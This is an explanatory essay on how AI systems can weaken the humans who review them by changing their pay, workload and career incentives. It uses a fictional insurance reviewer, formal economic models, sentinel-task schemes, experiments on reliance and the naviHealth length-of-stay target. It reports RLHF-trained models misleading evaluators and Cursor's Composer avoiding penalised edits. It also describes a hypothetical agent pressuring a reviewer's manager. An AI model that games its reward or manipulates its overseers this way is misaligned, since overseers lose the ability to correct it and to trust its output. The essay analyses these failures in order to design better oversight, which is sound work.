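# AI systems that shape the incentives of the humans who oversee them

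## What it means for an AI system to change its reviewers' incentives

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a person check what the system produces. A radiologist confirms a reading, a programmer accepts or rejects suggested code, and an insurance employee signs off a decision on a claim. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains, the purpose is to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The system being checked can affect its reviewers' pay, targets, workloads and careers. When it does, it changes their incentives, meaning what they stand to gain or lose by approving or rejecting an output.

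In this invented example, Marta reviews home-insurance claims. An AI system reads each file and recommends paying or refusing, and Marta either confirms the recommendation or changes it. She handles 800 claims a month, and her employer pays her a monthly bonus of €300 if she agrees with the system on at least 95 per cent of them. Confirming a recommendation takes her about ten minutes. Changing one takes twenty-five, because she has to write a justification. Her manager also receives a list of the reviewers who change the most recommendations.

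Near the end of the month, Marta has changed 40 recommendations, exactly 5 per cent of her total. Her next file is a claim for a flooded kitchen. The system recommends refusing it as a slow leak, which the policy excludes. On page nine, a plumber's report describes a burst pipe, which the policy covers. Marta reads the report and knows the recommendation is wrong. Nothing will happen to her if she confirms it, but if she changes it, her agreement rate for the month will end at 94.9 per cent at best, and she will lose €300, fall another fifteen minutes behind and move up the manager's list.

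The insurer set the target, but the system's error rate determines whether Marta loses money by checking honestly. In a month when 3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she can correct all 24 errors and keep her bonus. With the same target in a month when 8 per cent are wrong, she faces 64 errors, and correcting the forty-first costs her €300.

Marta is a reviewer, or overseer: a person whose job includes approving, correcting, rating or stopping an AI system's output. Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and usually sets the reviewer's pay and targets. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system produced. An incentive channel is a route by which the system's output changes what a reviewer gains or loses, and Marta's job has four of them:

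- Metrics: each recommendation she disputes lowers her agreement rate.
- Pay: the agreement rate decides whether she gets the €300.
- Workload: long or doubtful files lengthen her queue, whatever her targets are.
- Career and reputation: her manager sees who disagrees most often.

Workload can affect reviewers' incentives even when there is no bonus. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Paperwork can also affect reviewers' incentives by putting their reputation at stake. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest that reviewers who must file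 a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain themselves well.

### Seeing the error and approving it anyway

Reviewers also approve bad output for reasons that have little to do with incentives. A rough calculation separates those cases from the ones where incentives matter. Suppose *p* is Marta's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *v* is the value to her of stopping an error, including professional pride and fear of a complaint as well as money, and *c* is the burden on her of overriding. She overrides when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. With the plumber's report in front of her, *p* is close to 1, so she holds back because *c* is too high.

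A deceived reviewer has the wrong *p* because the output misleads her. If the system had written a smooth summary that left out the plumber's report, Marta might have approved the refusal in good faith. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this kind of failure in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings. The training made wrong answers more convincing, and the share of answers that human evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on a question-answering task and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on a programming task.

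Automation bias also distorts *p*, but through how the reviewer treats the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Marta would show it if she skimmed past page nine because the system is usually right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The product was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the size of the drop may be different in a working clinic.

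Teaching people about AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, part of it on evaluating AI output critically. They could consult a chatbot's diagnoses or ignore them. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, while those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent.

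More training might still help a reviewer who overlooks errors, but it wouldn't help Marta, who has already found the error and needs a lower *c*.

In practice, these failures often occur together, and an acceptance rate alone cannot separate them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. One failure can also lead to another. Sterz and colleagues note that a long run without bad consequences may produce "learned carelessness", which they interpret as a possible lapse of self-control or a shift in what the overseer is trying to do. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask reviewers for a second, private judgement that affects neither their scores nor their workload. A reviewer who identifies an error in private but approved it in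 the live queue has an incentive problem.

### What oversight assumes about the overseer

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, define human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer's presence alone does not make oversight effective. Marta monitored the system correctly, but the family with the flooded kitchen still received a refusal.

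The definition assumes that the overseer shares its goal. Gaube and colleagues recognize that this may not hold. They say that oversight staff need motivation that fits the task, and they count willingness among the preconditions for intervening. They also list effort, economic cost and harm to reputation among the factors that affect whether an intervention is feasible, and they warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. But their model connects the AI-assisted task to its overseers through two main processes, monitoring and intervention. It has no obvious place for cases where the output under review changes the overseer's bonus or queue.

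Sterz and colleagues include motive in their definition of effective oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control, and "fitting intentions" (she wants to reduce the risk). Marta can change the recommendation, knows that it is wrong, and has self-control. She fails only the fourth condition, because of what Sterz and colleagues call conflicting interests.

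The account treats the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so Marta is responsible for the wrongful refusal even though her employer penalized the correct decision. The account also allows several parties to share responsibility, and an insurer that knew the effect of its target and could have changed the target would be responsible too.

### Why a corrupted approval matters twice

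Marta's approval lets one error through. It may also teach the system something, because many AI systems learn from what people accept.

The basic mechanism is the reward, a score that training pushes the system to increase. The system tries varied behaviour, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simple example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, a suggestion scores 0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion whenever that chance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it still counts acceptances.

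For longer outputs, such as explanations or summaries, developers often use human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect and often inconsistent. In the usual method, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) outlines, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the main model. They can repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

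Both methods treat approval as a sign of quality. If the insurer retrains its system on reviewers' decisions, the refusal of the flooded-kitchen claim enters the data as correct, with no record of the €300. One such entry hardly matters, but a bonus rule pushes every reviewer in the department the same way, so their mistakes will not cancel out as random ones tend to.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this can become a feedback loop. Tired or disengaged overseers approve quickly, training counts the approvals as success, and the system drifts towards confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which weaken scrutiny further. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training rewards approval rather than the intended target, which is correct action that somebody has examined. They present the loop as a possibility,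 and their main concern is fatigue and loss of skill. The argument also applies to approvals influenced by pay, since training uses the approval but not the reason for it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels. The model scored higher when it was tested against labels made this way. Each item had several defensible answers, so the shift does not prove that the labels got worse. But a deployer who tests a system against its reviewers' past approvals may partly be measuring the system's own influence on those reviewers.

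### Unintended, selected and planned influence

An AI system can come to change its reviewers' incentives in three ways. Each has a different cause and so would need a different remedy.

Influence is unintended when the system changes a reviewer's incentives only because of how the workplace is arranged. Marta's case is an example, since the system would make the same recommendation if she had no bonus. Researchers who study AI systems' own incentives to influence people disagree about whether to count such side effects. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something, such as a user's opinions, only if controlling it is a means of gaining reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion that includes accidental influence. The broader notion seems better for workplaces, because Marta loses the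 same €300 whether or not the influence is intended.

The remedy for unintended influence is to change the reviewers' targets, bonuses and paperwork. This is difficult even for a deployer that pays purely for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying reviewers for accurate output costs more and more as the AI's errors become rarer, a result called incentive collapse. The paper proposes rewarding reviewers for checking by using sentinel tasks, which are test items with a known AI error mixed into the queue.

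Selected influence arises when training or product testing favours outputs that change reviewers' incentives, without any plan to do so. Suppose the insurer's supplier tests several versions of the system and keeps the one with the fewest overrides. One version attaches thirty pages of supporting material to each refusal, and a reviewer who wants to disagree has to answer all of it. Reviewers override that version least, so the supplier keeps it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the general problem using a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting users better or by changing them so that they become easier to predict.

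Something close to this has happened in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of editing fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. The company describes the model as "recognizing" that it would escape punishment, but repeated adjustment towards a higher score is enough to explain the behaviour. Training favoured behaviour that raised the model's own score, but this did not change what any programmer earned.

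Changing the terms of Marta's bonus would not eliminate the thirty-page files, because the supplier's test would still favour them. The remedy has to address the process that selects for such files. Examples include auditing what the supplier's tests reward and using myopic training, in which an action earns no credit for effects that appear at later steps.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as email. Its influence is planned when it acts in order to change what a reviewer gains or loses. For example, an agent that handles claims might write to Marta's manager that her overrides are delaying payments, just before she reviews its next batch. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates a system's incentives from its intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if one can understand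 it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which requires no claim about consciousness. A deployer can counter planned influence by restricting whom the agent may contact, keeping the reviewer's identity and targets from it, and having someone else read its messages, though none of these measures would have saved Marta's bonus.

The three can be hard to distinguish from the outside. A thirty-page file could come from a careless template, a supplier's test or an agent's plan, and a definition that rests on how one can "understand" a system leaves room to argue about whether the agent had a plan. A deployer that cannot tell which it faces has reason to start with its own pay and workload rules, because it can inspect them directly and because a training process or a scheming agent would also have to work with them.

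## Why a reviewer stops checking: effort, pay and the cost of disagreeing

An insurer that wanted Marta to check honestly might replace the agreement bonus with pay for correct decisions. That works poorly when the AI system is good, because most of her decisions will be correct whether or not she reads the files. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A rational firm may then delay adopting a better system, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

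### Paying for accuracy when errors are rare

Yin and colleagues generalize the paradox in a mathematical model. An AI system gives a wrong output with probability *p*, its error rate over the whole queue rather than Marta's doubt about a single file. The reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. Effort takes *c*(*e*) in time and concentration, and each extra bit takes at least as much as the last. When the output is wrong, she catches the error with probability *q*(*e*), which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The deployer sees only whether the outputs she submits are right, not how much effort she makes, and pays her on that basis.

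For a worked example, let *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, and let the deployer pay *R* for each correct output. The reviewer's expected payoff per task is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *pR* and her costs at the rate *e*, so she stops adding effort when *e* = *pR*. If the AI errs on one task in ten, a payment of 5 for each error she catches leads her to choose an effort of 0.5, and she catches half the errors. If it errs on one task in a hundred, the same payment leads to an effort of only 0.05, and the deployer has to raise the payment to 50 to restore her effort to 0.5.

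Nearly all of that money rewards her for the AI's accuracy. With *p* at 0.01 and *R* at 50, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 49.50 per task on average, and one who catches half the errors earns 49.75. The extra 0.25 is enough to motivate her because the effort costs her only 0.125. But the deployer pays almost 50 per task and she catches only one error in every 200 tasks, so each error caught costs the deployer about 9,950, compared with 95 at the higher error rate.

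Yin and colleagues prove that every linear scheme has this problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer cares only about her average earnings, then keeping her effort above a given level costs at least *C*/*p* per task, where *C* depends on that level. Random spot checks do not lower this cost, because a reviewer who is checked on one task in twenty needs a payment twenty times as large on those tasks.

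Their second result covers any scheme that depends only on accuracy, including threshold bonuses and comparisons with other reviewers' answers. The required pay again grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, though it may grow only as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. When errors are rare, effort barely changes accuracy, so pay has to rise steeply with accuracy to make the effort worthwhile. A linear scheme has to be that steep everywhere. A curved scheme can confine the steep part to the top of the range, but the increases there still add up. In the worked example, the minimum pay per task is about 0.75 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 1.32 at 1 per cent and 1.90 at 0.1 per cent, a much slower rise than in the linear case.

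The proof also depends on requiring one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate, and on ruling out fines. A deployer that knows its current error rate is 1 per cent could offer a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 tasks with no mistakes. In the worked example, this keeps effort at 0.5 for about 0.50 per task. But the deployer has to verify all 100 outputs, and a reviewer who works exactly as hard as the deployer wants still loses the bonus in about four batches out of ten. If the error rate then falls to 0.1 per cent and nobody updates the bonus, her effort drops to about 0.07. A fine of 50 for each wrong output would also keep effort at 0.5 and would cost her only 0.25 per task on average, but few employers could collect it from someone who earns much less than that per file.

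Keeping reviewers checking costs less if the firm knows where the errors are. The Wharton summary advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the model supports this advice. Suppose the AI errs on 1 per cent of all files, and all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the queue. The error rate in that tenth is 10 per cent, so paying 5 per correct output on those files alone keeps effort there at 0.5. Averaged over the whole queue, this costs 0.475 per task instead of 49.75.

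AI can also make careful work expensive when errors are common. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. In the model, a careful worker always succeeds and a careless one succeeds with probability *q*. To get careful work, the firm has to pay at least the value of the extra effort divided by 1 − *q* for each success. If a careless worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the extra effort is worth 1 to her, the firm has to pay at least 10. If AI raises the value of the extra effort to 1.5, the firm has to pay at least 15. It may then offer a worse-paid job that asks for less, even when the careful job would create more value in total. A reviewer's job could then consist of clicking through a queue.

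### Adding a charge for disagreement

Yin and colleagues' model has no charge for overriding the AI, but adding one takes a single extra term. Let *k* be whatever an override costs the reviewer, such as a lower agreement score or fifteen minutes of paperwork. She pays it each time she catches an error, which happens with probability *pe*. Her expected payoff becomes

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *kpe* − *e*²/2,

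and she now stops at *e* = *p*(*R* − *k*). With *R* at 5, *k* at 2 and *p* at 0.1, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The table shows the effect of other charges when the AI makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs.

| Charge per override (*k*) | Effort (*e*) | Errors approved per 1,000 outputs | Share of outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 70 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90 | 99% |
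| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The charge discourages her from looking for errors as well as reporting them. Once *k* reaches *R*, she has no reason to open the file. Above that point, she will approve even an error she happens to notice, as Marta did with the plumber's report. Some employers impose such charges. The American company naviHealth, for example, gave staff a target for keeping patients' stays close to its algorithm's prediction.

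The deployer sets *R*, but the system's output can change *k*. If attaching thirty pages of supporting material to each refusal raises *k* from 2 to 4, reviewers let through 90 errors instead of 70. The system's approval rate rises from 97 to 99 per cent, although it is no more accurate.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never overrides a correct output and that she knows *p*, *R* and *k*. It also omits professional pride and concern for the claimant, which would act like a higher *R*, so real reviewers may check more than the formula predicts. Even with these motives, a larger *k* still means less checking.

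### Rewarding reviewers for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which give the reviewer a reason to check regardless of how often the AI errs. On each task, the deployer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong with probability *ρ*. The reviewer knows *ρ* but cannot tell which tasks are sentinels. She receives a bonus *b* for each sentinel she corrects.

In the worked example, the reviewer's effort becomes *e* = *ρb*. If 5 per cent of tasks are sentinels (*ρ* = 0.05) and the bonus *b* is 10, her effort is 0.5, whatever the AI's error rate. She catches half the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. The linear scheme cost 49.75 for the same effort at an error rate of 1 per cent. The deployer also has to prepare the sentinels, pay for the time reviewers spend on them, and make sure a missed one never reaches a customer.

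The charge for overriding still applies when a deployer adds sentinels, because it covers planted errors as well as real ones. With *k* at 2 and the AI erring on 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, the reviewer's effort under the same sentinel scheme is only 0.21. A deployer that adds sentinels but keeps its agreement target would get less than half the checking it planned for.

The scheme's main weakness is that reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors. A reviewer's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. If she puts the chance at 4 per cent instead of 5, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always spot the sentinels before doing any work, she will check those and approve everything else.

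Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels. The deployer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural errors. Or it can reuse real mistakes that reviewers have already corrected. Because these are the AI's own errors, a reviewer should have to check the output to find them. However, the supply is limited, and mistakes from an older version may stand out if the system's writing style has since changed.

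An obvious sentinel can still be useful if the reviewer has to do the work to find it. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into reading, and the correction takes a moment. In a claims file, it may therefore be better to plant the error on page nine than in the summary.

The evidence for the scheme so far comes from theory and simulation. Yin and colleagues combined it with a method for choosing which items to send to human labellers, and estimated that reaching the same precision would cost about 80 per cent less than with standard methods on a survey dataset, and about 70 per cent less on a protein dataset. The combination still did better than those methods when the simulated labellers could partly recognize sentinels, or responded to money only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as planned. But the simulated labellers followed the effort formula. People who know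 that some of their tasks are traps may respond in ways the formula leaves out, such as resenting the traps or sharing tips on how to spot them.

### When silence is worth buying

In these models the reviewer deals only with the deployer. Economists have also studied what happens when the person being supervised can reward the supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) describes an organization with three levels: a principal who owns the results, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent.

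In one of his examples, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. The engineer can hide faults but cannot invent them, because the worker would challenge the report. If the worker has no way to reward the engineer in secret, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then loses nothing by reporting honestly, and the owner can use the reports to set the worker's pay.

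Hidden rewards undo this arrangement. A bad report costs the worker money, so he gains by paying the engineer part of that amount to stay silent, and the engineer, on a flat salary, has no reason to refuse. The owner can't fix this by paying the engineer for reported faults, because the engineer and the worker could then profit by making bad parts and splitting the payment. In this extreme case the reports are worthless, and the owner would do better without an engineer. Supervision still has some value if the owner can also observe a result that reflects the quality of the work and tie the engineer's pay to it.

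Tirole gives no general price for preventing the bargain, but a calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a bad report would cost the agent €1,000, and each euro he spends on favours is worth 60 cents to the supervisor. The most he can offer for silence is worth €600 to the supervisor, so the principal must pay at least that much for each bad report. If 5 per cent of inspections turn up damaging evidence, this adds €30 to the average cost of an inspection. If favours were worth their full cost, the principal would have to pay the supervisor the whole €1,000 taken from the agent, and the agent and supervisor together would lose nothing by bad work. *Essays on coalition formation under asymmetric information*, a thesis that formalizes Tirole's hierarchy, also finds that the principal can design a collusion-free contract at some additional cost. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*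 (2010) argues that Tirole's published article contains an error, but the calculation above does not rely on the article's formal results.

Most of the rewards Tirole describes are favours, because cash leaves evidence. Workers avoid strikes and complaints that would make trouble for their foreman. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with and take the blame for officials' failures. An AI system can do similar favours for its reviewer by keeping files short, the queue manageable and the agreement score good.

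The comparison with Tirole's model breaks down because the payer is different. In the model, the agent pays for silence, so he won't pay more than he stands to lose. An AI system has no money, so any reward that reaches the reviewer comes from the deployer. Here, the insurer pays Marta's €300. If it also offered her €100 for each error she reported, the two payments would conflict on the forty-first override, when she would gain €100 but lose €300.

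That also makes the problem easier to fix. Tirole's principal cannot see the hidden rewards, or cannot prove what they are for, but the insurer can find Marta's bonus in its own payroll and change the rule. This may cost far less than outbidding a bribe. Favours that come through workload are harder to see, since nobody records that a reviewer had less work because she approved everything.

A bribe also needs an understanding between two parties, which Tirole thinks usually grows out of a long relationship. Marta needs no understanding with the AI system, because the bonus rule pays her automatically. When the influence is unintended, the system isn't trying to keep her silent. Selected influence comes closer to Tirole's model, since training or product testing keeps the versions that make approval worthwhile. Planned influence by an AI agent fits it best, because the agent offers the reviewer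 something to get an approval.

These differences affect which remedies are likely to work. Tirole suggests moving supervisors between jobs, hiring outsiders and running the organization by impersonal rules. Moving supervisors breaks up personal loyalties, but Marta's replacement would face the same system under the same bonus rule. Outside auditors are more promising as long as their pay does not depend on agreement, and an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested similar reforms.

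Flat pay keeps Tirole's engineer honest when nobody can bribe him, but he sees the faults without effort, while Marta has to read as far as page nine. A flat salary would remove her reason to hide an error but give her no reason to look for one. Combining it with a bonus for sentinels would address both problems. Tirole also points out that a supervisor who decides, before the agent acts, how hard to look may cover up mistakes, because reporting one amounts to admitting that he supervised too little. Marta could face the same temptation if she found an error of a kind she had been approving for months.

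### What people do when checking pays

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small payments change how much people rely on AI. It starts from a rule for a rational person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts when the AI's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus *λ*/(*γ* + *β*), where *λ* is what she would pay to avoid the effort, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and she would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort. She will then accept advice that is up to about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own answer. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own, she will accept advice that is right only 64 per cent of the time, even if she knows both figures.

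In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the task themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence if they had solved the task themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum from these payments was £1.80 in every group.

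| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then submitted the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

A few pence were enough to change how people worked, as the theory predicts. But the fixed bonus rewarded them for choosing to solve, and many collected it by submitting the answer the AI had already given. Some commented that they did this for the money. The targeted bonus worked better where human judgement was most useful, though it also increased mental strain and reduced the number of images people completed. The overall gain in accuracy was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues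 report it as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group it is much less certain than the large drop in reliance.

The bonus works like a negative *k* because it pays people for declining the AI's answer. It failed in the fixed version, which is a warning to deployers considering rewarding overrides directly, since reviewers could then earn money by changing outputs that were fine. A sentinel bonus avoids this because it depends on correcting an error that the deployer knows is there.

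Holstein and colleagues did not vary how reliable the AI was across groups, so their experiment provides little evidence about incentive collapse. A larger study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), comes closer to testing it. The researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and each person judged 30. For each statement, participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements marked 70 per cent were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate estimates of their own gave them a better chance of winning $20.

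Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when it gave it a 50 per cent chance. This fits the model, in which people make less effort when the AI is less likely to be wrong. But the drop was smaller than the formula *e* = *pR* predicts. Effort should fall to zero when the AI has no chance of being wrong, and this complete incentive collapse did not appear. Some of the remaining time went on unavoidable reading and clicking, but habit, curiosity or distrust may also lead people to check.

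In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues recruited new participants and had each of them judge some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. With the estimate, participants consulted outside sources for 63.0 per cent of statements instead of 69.4 per cent, and spent 44.6 seconds on each instead of 48.3. They were still more accurate, at 72.3 per cent against 68.9, because the AI's information raised accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it. The researchers estimated that the reduced effort noticeably worsened people's own judgement only on statements the AI was confident were false, where the share they would have got right from their own judgement alone fell by 2.7 percentage points.

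So checking less is not always a failure. These participants trusted the AI too little. They would have done better to copy its answer when it was fairly confident either way, and their main mistake was trusting their own evidence too much. But the confidence figures they saw were accurate. A reviewer who checks less whenever a system reports high confidence is relying on it to do so only when it is right.

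In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated results for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people respond to its estimates as the 2024 participants did. The best arrangement would send 13.9 per cent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Human help would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's solo accuracy, down from 2.3. If people made every decision with the AI's estimate in front of them, accuracy would be 83.0 per cent, below the 86.4 per cent the AI would reach alone.

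On these numbers, a deployer would get less from human checking at the same time as the contracting paradox made it more expensive. But the study counts every error equally, and its participants were not paid for disagreeing and faced no penalty for an override beyond the effort it took. An insurer may keep reviewers mainly to catch the few mistakes that would ruin a family, and average accuracy is little help in judging whether catching those is worth the expense.

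## Reviewers graded on agreement with the AI

naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for insurers, set its staff a target similar to Marta's fictional 95 per cent. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described it in a 2023 series, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They used internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, disputes much of their account. It is also the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

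### What nH Predict estimates, and who can extend a stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients go from hospital to a nursing home for daily nursing and therapy. Medicare typically allows up to 100 days of this, as long as the patient needs skilled care every day. Insurers pay naviHealth to review these stays and judge when patients no longer need that care.

The reviews involve an algorithm called nH Predict. A staff member enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat or get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how long the patient will stay, and how much therapy and what follow-up care they will need. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days. naviHealth has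 published no studies of how accurate these estimates are.

The front-line reviewers are care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator may approve more days of care but may not refuse them. If she can't establish that the care is still necessary, she passes the case to a physician, who decides. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators use the software to plan discharges and help schedule the next review.

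Former coordinators gave Ross and Herman a less generous account, saying that physicians turned down most requests to extend a stay. In both accounts, only a physician can issue a denial, but the coordinator decides whether to press for more days, and naviHealth gave the coordinator a target.

### From 3 per cent to 1 per cent

In 2022, coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict estimated. In 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to each coordinator's patients as a group, so if nH Predict estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay about 101 days in total. If one patient needed five extra days, the other nine had to stay about four fewer days in total than estimated.

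One coordinator told Ross and Herman about a caseload of 27 patients, which had recently risen to 40 in a single week. Suppose nH Predict allots each of the 27 patients 17 days, or 459 days altogether. The 2022 target leaves almost 14 spare days for the whole group. The 2023 target leaves fewer than five, so one patient who needs an extra week is enough to miss it.

The target would be hard to meet honestly even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose patients' real needs vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of eight days. The average need across 27 patients will then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 days (8/√27), while the target allows an average overrun of only 0.17 days. A coordinator who gives every patient the right number of days will miss the target by chance about 46 per cent of the time. Over 400 patients, she will still miss it about a third of the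 time. Since she can't control how sick her patients are, the number of days she requests is what she can adjust to meet the target.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients soon go back to hospital or choose to recover at home. If these count at their actual length, a patient who returns to hospital three days into a predicted 17-day stay would improve the coordinator's score despite the bad outcome, because the 14 unused days would offset 14 extra days for her other patients.

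Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Managers questioned whether people who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former coordinator to speak under her own name, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show whether missing the target alone would have led to dismissal.

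UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to use it that way. It said physicians make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it does not judge employees solely on how closely they match the algorithm. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was one of several metrics and that when someone missed it, supervisors looked into why.

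The reply doesn't remove the incentive. In the formal model, any penalty for overriding the AI reduces checking, and a metric can penalize overrides even if it is only part of a performance review. For example, a coordinator who expects her supervisor to ask about every overrun already has a reason to avoid overruns.

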